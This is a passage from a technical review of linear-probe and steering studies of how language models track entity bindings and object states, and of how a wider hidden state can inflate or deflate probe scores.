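The threshold probably depends on how hard the task is. In the earlier study by Ravulapalli and colleagues, a second implementation used four pairs and no distracting tokens. On the trials that the models got wrong, probes beat the baseline of 0.25 on all eight models, including one with only 0.5B parameters, with accuracies from 0.474 to 0.799. A small model may well bind a few pairs but lose them when the list grows or when random tokens separate the list from the question.

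The evidence for a plateau above 1B is also weaker than it looks. The earlier study used eight pairs and 64 random tokens, and chose the probe's layer on separate trials instead of always using the middle layer. The table gives its results for two families, Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For the middle column, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about every noun in turn, so a probe that detected only the listed words, or only the most recent one, would score exactly 0.125.

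| Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe accuracy, every noun queried | Probe accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.077 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.226 | 0.300 | 0.235 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.259 | 0.714 | 0.639 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.374 | 0.662 | 0.529 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.230 | 0.379 | 0.337 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.173 | 0.159 | 0.086 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.447 | 0.543 | 0.339 |
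| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.571 | 0.515 | 0.276 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.979 | 0.978 | too few errors |

The smallest model in each family is at or near the baseline, which is consistent with the threshold. But in Pythia the probe's accuracy peaks at 1.4B and then falls by almost half at 6.9B. The probe had at most 400 trials to learn from, which is few for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. That can't fully explain the drop, because the 6.9B model's own answers were also worse than the 2.8B model's. In Qwen2.5 the 3B model does worse than the 1.5B model by every measure, but the 14B model is nearly perfect.

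Differences between model families can be larger than any of the differences above. The probe scored 0.752 on OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, and 0.213 on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a code model five times the size. Experimental details matter about as much. For Pythia-1.4B, the final probe accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.71 in the fixed-layer experiment, 0.714 in the table above, and 0.972 in another implementation, which used six pairs and a single layer chosen in advance on separate trials.

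Ravulapalli and Chadha also report figures for OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The probe finished at 2.33 times the baseline on the 1B model and 1.58 times on the 13B model, so the larger model did worse. They warn against relying on this result because their release lacks the code that produced the figures, so nobody can check how the layer was chosen or how the trials were built. The probe finished at only 1.20 times the baseline on the 7B model, but that series has six saved copies and stops after 34 billion tokens, a small part of the model's training.

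In a separate experiment, the probe scored much higher on the fully trained OLMo-2-7B, reaching 0.787 on the base model and 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses. The model's own errors fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials. A probe's score can therefore rise substantially without a change in the number of parameters.

### Steering a model towards the decoded answer

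If a larger model held its bindings in a more usable form, it might respond better when someone pushes its hidden state towards the right answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this at two sizes. Where the probe and the model disagreed, they replaced the hidden state h with

h′ = h + 0.5‖h‖u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and u is a unit vector pointing from the model's answer towards the answer the probe decoded. The remaining layers then ran as usual. Two comparison versions pointed u towards the correct answer, which a user of the method wouldn't know, or in a random direction. The table shows how many of the model's errors each version repaired at three points in training.

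| Model | Training step | Errors | Repaired, towards correct answer | Repaired, towards probe's answer | Repaired, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

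At the end of training, pushing the model towards the probe's answer corrected 64% of errors in the 1.4B model and 55% in the 6.9B model, so the larger model showed no sign of having a binding that is easier to act on. Because the probe is sometimes wrong, the push can also spoil correct answers, so its effect on all trials matters more. At step 8,000, the push slightly lowered overall accuracy at both sizes. At step 143,000, it raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753 in the 1.4B model and from 0.321 to 0.597 in the 6.9B model.

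The middle rows suggest that the probe came to supply the correct answer more often during training. At step 8,000, pushing the 1.4B model towards the correct answer already repaired 80% of its errors, but the probe seldom supplied that answer. This agrees with a separate count on the same model, where the probe was right on 23% of errors at step 1,000 and on 83% at the end. In the 6.9B model, however, the response to a push towards the correct answer also grew a lot between step 8,000 and the end. Ravulapalli and Chadha can't separate the two causes, because they didn't save the probe's target for each trial and the steered layer differs between steps.

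The effect of steering depends more on model family than on size. In the earlier study, steering raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B by 0.430 but that of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B by only 0.095. Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.112, and Qwen2.5-14B gained almost nothing because it was already right 89% of the time. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even steering towards the correct answer repaired only 18% of errors, so a better probe wouldn't have helped much at that layer.

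### Whether the model loses what the probe finds

When a probe is right on most of a model's errors, it is tempting to conclude that the model had the answer and lost it on the way to the output. The small example with the scores 0 and Z − 2 has already shown why this doesn't follow. Ravulapalli and Chadha turn the point into a test. Let Z be the correct answer, R the final hidden state at the query, and S the list of scores for the candidate answers. The model computes S from R, so S can't contain anything about Z that R lacks:

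H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S)

H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows R. If the two sides are equal, the scores keep all the information R has about Z, and an ideal decoder would do equally well with either. If an ideal decoder does better with R, the last step has lost some of that information.

A decoder trained on the final hidden states of Pythia-1.4B and another trained on its scores did about equally well on the fully trained model's 193 errors, when tested on prompts with a different wording. The difference in log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.007 in favour of the scores, with a 95% interval from 0.179 in their favour to 0.162 against, so decoding from the scores was not detectably worse.

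The test was weak, though. The decoders were right on only 14% and 18% of those errors, close to random guessing among the six listed words, so neither had learned much that carried over to the new wording. At step 1,000, the decoder trained on the scores also did far better than the one trained on the hidden states. This would be impossible with ideal decoders, because the scores are computed entirely from the hidden state. The likely cause is the small training set, which had 20 examples for each answer.

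The scores show some progress during training. The correct word ranked second in 12 of 232 errors at step 1,000 and in 43 of 193 at the end, but the fully trained model still ranked it third or lower in most cases.

### One queried box or all seven

Binding probes do much worse once the text changes the pairs. When a later instruction overwrote a pair, the probe's accuracy in the cases Pythia-1.4B got wrong was close to chance, and adding the overwriting rule to the prompt didn't improve the model's answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha found one exception when six models tracked a variable through short Python programs. In the cases the models got wrong, a probe recovered the right value several times more often than chance, but it never did better than a decoder could have done using the models' own output scores.

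Tang and colleagues tested whether a large enough model keeps a running record, updating the contents of every box as it reads. They used 100 probes, one for each object that can appear in their puzzles. Each probe has eight possible answers, the seven boxes and "not present". In the example puzzle, the correct answer is a box for eight probes and "not present" for the other 92, including the one for the jar. Because "not present" is so often correct, they scored only the objects that the text mentions. A second set of 100 probes predicts only whether each object is in the box the question is about.

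In CodeLlama-13B, as the first section described, only the probes for the queried box did well. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-70B, even though that model is much better at the task. With two worked examples in the prompt, it listed the contents of the queried box exactly in 91.3% of cases after one change to that box and in 57.3% after seven, compared with 16.1% and 6.9% for CodeLlama-13B. The two models also differ in generation and training data, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. But even the stronger model's final hidden state contains no usable list of the other boxes.

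The running record might be stored earlier in the text, at the sentences that describe the changes. Tang and colleagues therefore trained probes at each mention of a box in those sentences to predict what that box held at that moment. Accuracy was 88% for the 13B model and 85% for the 70B model, but these figures overstate how well the probes worked, because most objects are absent from any given box. The probes detected 29% of the objects that were in the box at 13B and 51% at 70B (recall). Of the objects they detected, 13% and 15% were really there (precision). The probes therefore recovered more of the box's contents from the larger model, but about six out of seven detections were still wrong. At the last token of the question, recall for the 13B model was 63% and precision was 57%.

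The model can answer without a running record because it has attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Tang and colleagues traced four groups of these heads in CodeLlama-13B. In early layers, heads at the first mention of Box 1 collect the position of the box's object in the order of the text. When Box 1 appears again in the question, heads in the middle layers fetch that position from the earlier mention. Other heads pass it on to the last token, where heads in later layers look up the object at that position and raise its score. The model does nearly all of this after it reaches the box's name in the question. Information about an object added later takes a similar route.

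In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version of the task and found that accuracy generally rose with size within a model family, including the four GPT-2 models from 117M to 1.5B parameters. In the largest GPT-2 model, the attention heads that mattered most did a similar kind of lookup, attending strongly to the object's destination in the last relevant move.

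Removal works differently, and here the lack of a running record causes errors. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks a removed object with a tag that makes it a less likely answer for every box, not just the one it was removed from. This causes no errors in the standard puzzles, because each object appears only once. They therefore wrote puzzles in which the tag should cause errors. For example, the hat is in Box 3, the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, and the question is what Box 3 contains. The table gives the share of cases in which the model wrongly left the object out of its answer.

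| Puzzle | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to remove an object from a box that doesn't hold it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object and one loses it | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The larger model is better on all three and almost perfect on the last. But it still gets the hat in Box 3 wrong half the time, so it probably doesn't keep an accurate list of each box's contents. Switching off the tag at the removed object corrected 59% of the 70B model's failures on that puzzle, which is good evidence that the tag was a main cause.

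These results count against the idea that size alone makes a model keep a running world state. A transformer can attend to every earlier token when a question arrives, so it has little need to store the contents of seven boxes in one vector beforehand. More parameters can improve this lookup instead. But the evidence comes from linear probes at a few tokens in two models, and such probes could miss a record that is spread over many tokens or stored nonlinearly.

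### Keeping only what the task needs

Li, Cao and Cheung had already argued in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (NeurIPS 2024) that probing for the complete state of a world is too strict a test. A model that has to count the objects in each box, for example, doesn't need to track which object is which. They gave models a row of containers, the current and desired arrangements of the objects, and the task of choosing moves, such as grabbing a letter from a basket. They then probed for general facts about the world, such as which container holds each object, and for facts that matter for reaching the goal, such as which object to handle next and which direction to go for it.

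They adjusted each probe's score x for the score β of random guessing:

recovery rate = max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β) × 100%

Their size comparison used Pythia-70M and two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, which they list at 3.8B and 17B parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, facts about the next step became easier to recover, while the recovery rate for where each object was stored hardly changed. This is weak evidence that size matters, because the smallest model comes from a different family than the other two and only the 17B model was reasonably good at the task. If size does have an effect, the comparison suggests that it mainly improves recovery of facts about the next step.

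Further training on the task had a similar effect without changing the model's size. It raised the success rate of Llama-2-13B from 3% to 88%, and the facts that improved were again mostly those about the next step. A probe could still recover the objects' locations almost perfectly from the hidden states at the words for the objects, but hardly at all from the hidden state that produced the next move. The division is much the same in the boxes task, where details stay at the words that introduced them until the model has to use one.

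### Human-level tracking at 410M parameters

Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the boxes task measures skill at puzzles more than ordinary reading, so they wrote short stories about people tidying a room. In one of the simpler stories, Emma puts a wallet into a bag, moves it from the bag to the box, and glances out of the window. In one continuation, she later takes the wallet out of the box and puts it into the bag. In the other, she takes it out of the bag and puts it into the basket. Only the first fits the story, because the wallet is in the box. The model passes if it assigns that continuation the higher probability, so it doesn't have to answer a question, and guessing gives 50%. The stories have five levels of difficulty, from one object in one container to four objects in four.

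Pythia's accuracy rose with each increase in model size, from 53.5% at 70M parameters to 89.6% at 12B. Drożdż and Heilbron also tested 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and were not given the hardest level. The 43 who scored at least 50% on the same kind of choice averaged 79.3%. Pythia reached that accuracy at 410M. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B were close to perfect at every level of difficulty.

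When a question has two options, answering a share p of the stories correctly without guessing and guessing on the rest gives a score of p + (1 − p)/2. On that assumption, Pythia-70M answered 7% of the stories without guessing, the human readers 59% and Pythia-12B 79%. A model with human-level accuracy would therefore still be guessing on 41% of the stories, which is well short of reliable.

OLMo 2 also improved with size up to 13B. Harder stories lowered the 1B model's accuracy by 18 percentage points and the 13B model's by 7. The 32B base model did worse than the 13B one, which Drożdż and Heilbron suggest may be due to changes in its training. Training to follow instructions improved the models' answers to direct questions about the stories by as much as 52 points, but it didn't improve their choice between continuations, and the 1B model's score on that task fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. A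 test that relies on direct answers can therefore make a small base model look much worse at tracking than it is.

### Why the binding probes fail at the same size

Pythia-410M matches human readers on these stories, but binding probes on the same model do no better than guessing. The model also fails the binding task itself, answering correctly 10.9% of the time against a 12.5% baseline, so the probe results are consistent with its behavior. The story and binding tasks have very different requirements.

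In the binding task, the model must keep six or eight arbitrary pairs apart. A story has at most four objects, and sentences like the ones that move them are common in any model's training text. The binding task also puts a block of distracting tokens between the list and the query (64 random tokens in the earlier study), while a story has a harmless sentence about a window or a phone. The 0.5B model succeeded with four pairs and no distraction, which suggests that these differences matter a lot.

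The tests also differ in how they measure what the model has tracked. A model passes a story test if it has even a slight preference for the correct one of two continuations, and any part of the network can contribute to that preference. A binding probe has to identify one word out of 25 from a single hidden state. A weak signal could therefore be enough for the model to choose the right continuation but far too weak for a probe trained on a few hundred examples to detect.

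The stories may also be easier than they look. In several of the examples Drożdż and Heilbron print, the wrong continuation takes the object out of a container the story hasn't mentioned, so a model that simply preferred containers from the story would get those right. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points when they replaced the objects with nonsense words or absurd choices such as a volcano, but they didn't change the containers in that check. Preferring mentioned containers doesn't help at the hardest level, where the story mentions all four, and this may partly explain why small models do worse on harder stories.

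Drożdż and Heilbron found a steady rise from 70M to 12B, but they measured only outputs, so we can't infer whether a probe would recover the wallet's place more accurately from a larger model. Training probes on the hidden states of the 410M and 1B models as they read these stories would show whether the threshold in the binding results comes from the models or from the random tokens.

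## How a wider hidden state can raise or lower a probe's score

Binding probes start to beat guessing somewhere between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Between those two models, the hidden state doubles in width from 1,024 to 2,048 numbers, which also doubles the number of weights in a linear probe. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their map probes on Llama-2, which have 4,096 to 8,192 weights per coordinate, allow "substantial memorization". Some of the rise in accuracy with model size could therefore come from the probe rather than the model.

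### Fitting meaningless labels

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how easily a linear classifier can fit labels that mean nothing. Take n points with d coordinates each and give every point one of two labels. There are 2ⁿ ways to do this. Cover counted the labellings that some linear classifier can reproduce without a single error:

C(n, d) = 2 × Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} (n−1 choose k)

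The formula assumes that any d of the points are linearly independent and that the classifier has no constant term. Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the share of all labellings that a linear classifier can fit. This share equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

With 4,000 examples, the 3,999 tosses give 1,999.5 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. At a width of 1,024 (Pythia-410M), the classifier can fit almost no labellings, because fewer than 1,024 heads would be about 31 standard deviations below the average. At 2,048 (Pythia-1.4B), it can fit about 94% of them. At 4,096 (Pythia-6.9B), it can fit all of them, because 3,999 tosses always give fewer than 4,096 heads. A probe trained on 4,000 random labels would therefore almost certainly fail to fit them all on Pythia-410M and would fit them perfectly on Pythia-6.9B, whatever either model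 had learned.

In regression the same effect grows more gradually. Suppose the target is pure noise, unrelated to the hidden states. Ordinary least squares approximates the n target values with the closest linear combination of the d columns of hidden-state values. These combinations form a d-dimensional space, and projecting a random vector of n numbers onto such a space keeps, on average, a fraction d/n of its squared length. The R² on the training data is therefore about d/n. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) derives the same straight line from a more general model, in which the training error on noise is proportional to 1 − d/n until it reaches zero at d = n.

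The training set for world places has 31,668 names, 80% of the total. A probe trained on this set to predict random noise would have a training R² of 0.02 with a hidden state of width 768 and 0.26 with one of width 8,192.

### Scores on new items

A good fit to noise doesn't carry over to unseen names, because the noise in the test set is independent of the noise in the training set. The fitted weights only add error. Njaradi and colleagues' formula for this added error, when d is smaller than n and the inputs follow a bell curve, is

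added error = σ² × d / (n − d)

where σ² is the variance that no linear probe could predict. The table applies both formulas to the place data, for regression without a ridge penalty. The last column assumes that the best possible linear probe would leave 10% of the variance unexplained at every width.

| Width | Model with this width | Training R² on noise | Test R² on noise | Test R² with 10% unpredictable |
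|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | Pythia-160M | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.898 |
| 2,048 | Pythia-1.4B | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.893 |
| 4,096 | Llama-2-7B | 0.13 | −0.15 | 0.885 |
| 8,192 | Llama-2-70B | 0.26 | −0.35 | 0.865 |

If a wider hidden state contained no additional information, its probe would score slightly lower on new names. The actual score on world places rose by 0.030 from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-70B, so memorisation can't explain the rise. Gurnee and Tegmark also tuned a ridge penalty, so the extra width alone would lower their scores by less than it does in the table. On a pure noise target, a well-tuned penalty would shrink the weights almost to zero and bring both scores close to zero.

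The added error grows without limit as d approaches n. Once d exceeds n, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and choosing the smallest such weights brings the error down again. But the training examples then provide no information about many directions in the hidden state.

Tests of entity state often have fewer training examples than the hidden state has dimensions. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared decoders on Pythia-1.4B using 20 training examples for each of 25 answers, or 500 examples for a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. Those examples span at most 500 dimensions, so the decoder learns nothing about the remaining 1,548. A place probe on the same model has about 15 training names per dimension. Cover's count implies that a linear classifier can fit every two-way labelling of 500 examples at any width of 500 or more, so perfect training accuracy would be meaningless on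 every Pythia model from 70M upwards.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much a wide input can worsen a decoder's score. At training step 1,000, log loss on the model's errors was 1.811 higher for the decoder that read all 2,048 numbers than for the one that read only the 25 answer scores, although the model computes those scores from the same numbers.

Njaradi and colleagues looked for this effect in Pythia models by training probes to classify sentences as positive or negative. They kept only the first m principal components of the hidden state and varied m. With 2,000 labelled sentences, accuracy was highest when they discarded some components, especially at later training checkpoints. With much larger training sets, accuracy kept rising as they added components. With only about 100 sentences, the best m was large again. They attribute this to sentiment aligning only weakly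 with the directions along which hidden states vary most. The 70M and 410M models behaved similarly across nine language tasks. When they corrupted some of the training labels, the best m fell.

Comparing model sizes on a few hundred examples can therefore bias the result against the larger model. This bias may have lowered the binding probe's score on Pythia-6.9B.

### More directions to combine

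Extra width can raise a score on new items only if the added directions carry information about the target, but each of them needs to carry very little. Suppose every entry of the hidden state equals a place's latitude plus independent noise with 99 times the variance of latitude. A single entry then gives an R² of 0.01. Averaging d entries divides the variance of the noise by d, so

R² = 1 / (1 + 99/d)

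This is 0.50 for 100 entries and 0.67 for 200. The probe on the wider state is more accurate even though no single entry is more informative.

An untrained network can also create useful directions. Let x be a number drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, and let the target be its absolute value. A linear probe on x has an R² of zero. If x passes through two fixed units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), their sum is the absolute value of x, so a linear probe on the two units predicts the target perfectly, even though neither unit has been trained. A wide random layer contains many units of this kind, and a probe can use whichever combinations help predict the target.

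Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, raised a classifier's accuracy by using random, untrained networks to widen its input. The networks turned pretrained word vectors of 300 numbers into a single vector for each sentence, and only the classifier was trained. When they averaged the word vectors directly, the classifier identified the type of a question with 81.5% accuracy. A random projection to 4,096 dimensions raised this to 88.8%, and another kind of random network with 24,576 dimensions reached 92.2%. InferSent, a trained sentence encoder with 4,096 dimensions, beat the best random network of the same width by only 1.7 points on average over ten tasks.

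Wieting and Kiela tried seven widths from 512 to 24,576, and accuracy usually rose with width. On some tasks it fell, probably from overfitting. When they randomly projected InferSent's vectors to 24,576 dimensions, the correlation with human ratings on one sentence-similarity task dropped from 0.885 to 0.795. A linear projection to more dimensions doesn't normally destroy information, so the drop must have come from fitting the model on top of the vectors.

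Researchers have since run similar baselines on transformers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places with Pythia-160M, averaging the vectors over each name's tokens. A ridge probe on the token embeddings, before any layer, had an R² of about 0.45. The experiment then compared the trained model with 100 copies that kept its embeddings but had random weights in every layer. In those copies, the score fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the last layer the gap between the trained model and the random copies was about 25 times the spread among the copies.

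Much of a small model's score on places comes from its embeddings. The random layers didn't help as Wieting and Kiela's networks did, perhaps because a transformer's layers have the same width as its embeddings, so they can mix the 768 numbers but can't turn them into a larger set. On another task, probes judged the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's hidden states. They beat guessing at every trained layer, but their scores didn't differ significantly at any layer from those on copies of BERT with random weights.

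*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested places on only one model, so it leaves open whether the random baseline rises with width. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives a partial answer by averaging the input embeddings of each place name in two larger models. R² was 0.52 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude in Pythia-2.8B, which has a width of 2,560, and 0.53 and 0.60 in Llama-2-7B, which has a width of 4,096. The wider embeddings gave almost no advantage. After the layers had processed the names, the scores were 0.76 and 0.79 in Pythia and 0.88 for both coordinates in Llama. The two models also differ in training text and tokenizer, but the gap between their scores arises in the layers, not from the size of the input embeddings.

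Barenholtz also appended 300 numbers from static embeddings to each hidden state, which raised R² by at most 0.01. Extra directions help little when the hidden state already contains the information they carry.

### Doubling the width by copying

Godey and colleagues repeated the entries of each hidden state to rule out width as the explanation for larger models' better scores. The probes then did slightly worse on every model.

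The algebra of ridge regression shows that this test couldn't have come out differently in any important way. Let A be the matrix of hidden states. The probe on the doubled matrix [A, A] has one block of weights, U, for the original entries and another, V, for the copies. It minimises

‖Y − A(U + V)‖² + λ(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²)

Only the sum W = U + V affects the predictions. The penalty can be rewritten using

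‖U‖² + ‖V‖² = ½‖U + V‖² + ½‖U − V‖²

For any given W, the penalty is smallest when U and V are equal, which makes the last term zero. The problem then becomes

‖Y − AW‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖²

This is ordinary ridge regression on A with half the penalty. If the experimenter tunes λ freely, the best λ on the doubled data is twice the old one and the predictions are identical. If λ stays fixed, duplication only weakens the penalty. The weaker penalty could cause a little more overfitting, which would explain a slight drop in score. Godey and colleagues don't report how they set the penalty.

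The copied entries also leave Cover's count unchanged, because they violate its assumption of linear independence and don't let the classifier fit any new labellings. In the averaging example, the copies would carry the same noise as the originals, so including them in the average would remove none of it. The test therefore rules out only an effect of the number of columns itself, which the algebra already rules out. Additional directions could still affect the score.

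A fairer test would pass the small model's hidden state through an untrained nonlinear layer as wide as the large model's hidden state. Wieting and Kiela similarly advise comparing a sentence encoder with a random projection of the same dimension, rather than with the shorter word vectors the encoder takes as input.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang introduced the scrambled-label check behind selectivity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes building the control by assigning a random tag to each distinct word and using that tag wherever the word appears. Hewitt and Liang call the result a control task.

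Selectivity is a probe's score on the real task minus its score on the random tags. It can reveal differences that don't show up in raw accuracy. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, was about as accurate as a random baseline but much more selective.

Control tasks remain a standard tool. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents them as a baseline for probes, and *What are They Thinking?* (2026) includes runs with random labels and random embeddings on seven models from 0.5B to 9B parameters. But they don't transfer easily to places. Pimentel and colleagues, who criticised the method in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), point out that a probe can memorise the tags of all the training words and guess the commonest tag for the rest. Its accuracy on the control is then

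1 − (share of test words not seen in training) × (error rate of guessing the commonest tag)

Almost none of the test names in the place data appear in the training set, so control accuracy is at chance level whatever the width. Subtracting it would not affect a comparison of model sizes. A control that gave the same random coordinates to all names ending in the same token would be more informative, because a probe could then apply what it had memorised to new names.

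The control score also depends on the model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, because the trained model's hidden states made words easier to tell apart. If larger models separate words better, they would have higher control scores and therefore lower selectivity at the same task accuracy.

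Even a probe that easily beats shuffled labels may owe part of its score to the extra directions in a wider hidden state. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports on a probe that predicts which prompts will derail a 70B model's responses. From layer 16 onwards, the probe beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels, and its balanced accuracy levelled off at 0.83 to 0.87. The same kind of probe still reached 0.72 on a 1B model that never gave such responses, because the prompts that derailed the larger model were also more ambiguous. The gap between the two scores might reflect the larger model's own behaviour, but the paper concedes that it might also come from a more detailed representation of the same prompt.

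Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, used a structured alternative instead of random labels. They trained a model on programs that steer a robot around a grid, then compared probes for the robot's true situation with probes for its situation under different rules. Both probes read the same hidden states, so width can't favour either, provided that the alternative is no harder to decode. They give two inequalities that define this condition, but checking them requires knowing what the training text would have looked like under the other rules, which is possible for invented programs but much harder for ordinary text. For places, one could move whole countries to false positions while keeping their shapes. A probe that had only memorised countries would do about as well on the false map as on the real one.

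### Description length, untrained copies and a common dimension

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures how few bits one person needs to send the labels to another when both have the hidden states. Without a probe, 500 labels with 25 equally likely values take log₂ 25, or 4.64, bits each and 2,322 bits in all. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits a small first block at 4.64 bits per label. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. After each block, they retrain the probe on everything sent so far, until all the labels have been sent.

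Memorising labels doesn't help the probe, because it must predict each label before training on it. The total code length also depends on how quickly the probe learns, so a wide state that needs thousands of examples gets a longer code than a narrow one that needs a hundred. The measure is therefore stricter than final accuracy, and it may penalise large models for width alone. A wide state still benefits from useful directions that an untrained network would also provide.

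Comparing each model with untrained copies of the same shape controls for the benefit of a wider hidden state. The copies have the same width, depth and number of probe weights, so any advantage of the real model must come from training. If the copies keep the trained embeddings, as in the test on Pythia-160M, the difference measures only what the layers add. If the embeddings are random too, it measures everything the model has learned. To study the effect of model size, the comparison has to be repeated at each size to see how the gap between the trained model and its copies changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the hidden states as an alternative that takes less compute, but this can't help with a ridge probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match without increasing its penalty, and its predictions stay the same.

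Researchers can train probes with the same number of weights on every model by first projecting each model's hidden states onto the same number of principal components, for example 300. Gurnee and Tegmark used this method to check for memorisation, and Barenholtz used it to compare transformers with static embeddings. However, the projection keeps the directions along which the hidden states vary most, which may not be the ones that encode latitude or dates. A model that encodes latitude along low-variance directions would lose more from the projection than one that encodes it along high-variance ones, even if both encode it equally well. Scores for several numbers of components are therefore more informative than a score for one.

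## Comparisons that separate width from size

When two models have hidden states of the same width, a linear probe has the same number of weights for both, so the probe's size can't explain why one model scores higher. Several public models have the same width but differ in depth, training text or total size.

### Models of equal width

Gurnee and Tegmark published their Pythia scores only as curves, so the gap between Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B, which both have a width of 4,096, has to be estimated from two other studies. Barenholtz probed Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on the same held-out places and got R² values of 0.74 and 0.87. In the data from Godey and colleagues, R² rose by about 0.16 for each tenfold increase in the size of Pythia models, so going from 2.8B to 6.9B should add about 0.06. That puts Pythia-6.9B near 0.80, about 0.07 below Llama-2-7B, which has the same width, depth and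 size. Llama-2-70B has ten times the parameters of Llama-2-7B and twice the width, but its R² is only 0.03 higher.

Width can't explain any of that 0.07. The larger training corpus might, but Llama-2 also had a different mix of sources, a different tokenizer and a different layer design.

The binding probes of Ravulapalli and colleagues allow more comparisons. The table groups their base models by width and omits widths that only one model has. Probe accuracies are from the test that queries every noun in turn, where a probe that ignores the pairing scores 0.125.

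| Width | Layers | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 16 | OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.229 | 0.235 |
| 2,048 | 16 | Pythia-1B | 0.226 | 0.300 |
| 2,048 | 24 | GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.204 | 0.351 |
| 2,048 | 24 | Pythia-1.4B | 0.259 | 0.714 |
| 2,048 | 24 | OPT-1.3B | 0.535 | 0.752 |
| 2,048 | 36 | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.356 | 0.343 |
| 4,096 | 32 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.273 | 0.213 |
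| 4,096 | 32 | Pythia-6.9B | 0.230 | 0.379 |
| 4,096 | 32 | OLMo-2-7B | 0.687 | 0.746 |

The range of probe accuracy is nearly the same for models with a width of 2,048 (0.235 to 0.752) as for models with a width of 4,096 (0.213 to 0.746). Accuracy can also differ widely between similar models. GPT-Neo-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B have the same width and depth, nearly the same number of parameters, and training text from the same collection, the Pile, but the probe is twice as accurate on Pythia-1.4B. Some other difference must be responsible, perhaps the way each model encodes token positions.

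Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B are a better pair to compare because they come from one family and were trained on the same text in the same order. The probe's accuracy rises from 0.300 on the 1B model to 0.714 on the 1.4B model, while the model's own accuracy rises by only 0.033. The 1.4B model has 24 layers instead of 16, but the extra layers may not explain the probe's improvement, because the larger model also has 50% more parameters outside its embeddings and twice as many attention heads in each layer.

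The gap between these two models also depends on how the experimenters fit the probe. Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the probe's penalty fixed. When Ravulapalli and Chadha used six pairs instead of eight and tuned the penalty by cross-validation, the 1B and 1.4B models scored within 0.06 of each other. Comparing these two models therefore doesn't establish that depth helps binding probes.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's results also help test whether extra probe weights caused the jump in accuracy between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, where the width doubles and the number of layers falls from 24 to 16. If the extra weights had caused it, accuracy should have risen again when the width next doubled, from 1.4B to 6.9B, but it didn't. The models' own answers also improved, from 0.109 on the 410M model to 0.226 on the 1B model in the study by Ravulapalli and colleagues. Those answers don't involve a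 probe, so at least part of the improvement is in the models.

### A narrower encoder with the same score

Encoders provide the reverse comparison, in which models of different widths get the same score. Godey and colleagues found that BERT-Large was as accurate on coordinates as Pythia-1B, although BERT-Large has half the width (1,024 against 2,048) and a third of the parameters (336M against 1B).

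The two models also differ in many other ways. BERT learns by filling in missing words. It was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and the place names in the test come from Wikipedia, so BERT probably had an unusually large share of relevant text for its size. The BERT models did better than Godey and colleagues expected, and better than other encoders such as RoBERTa. RoBERTa-Large has the same width and depth as BERT-Large, but its training text was much larger and came mostly from the web.

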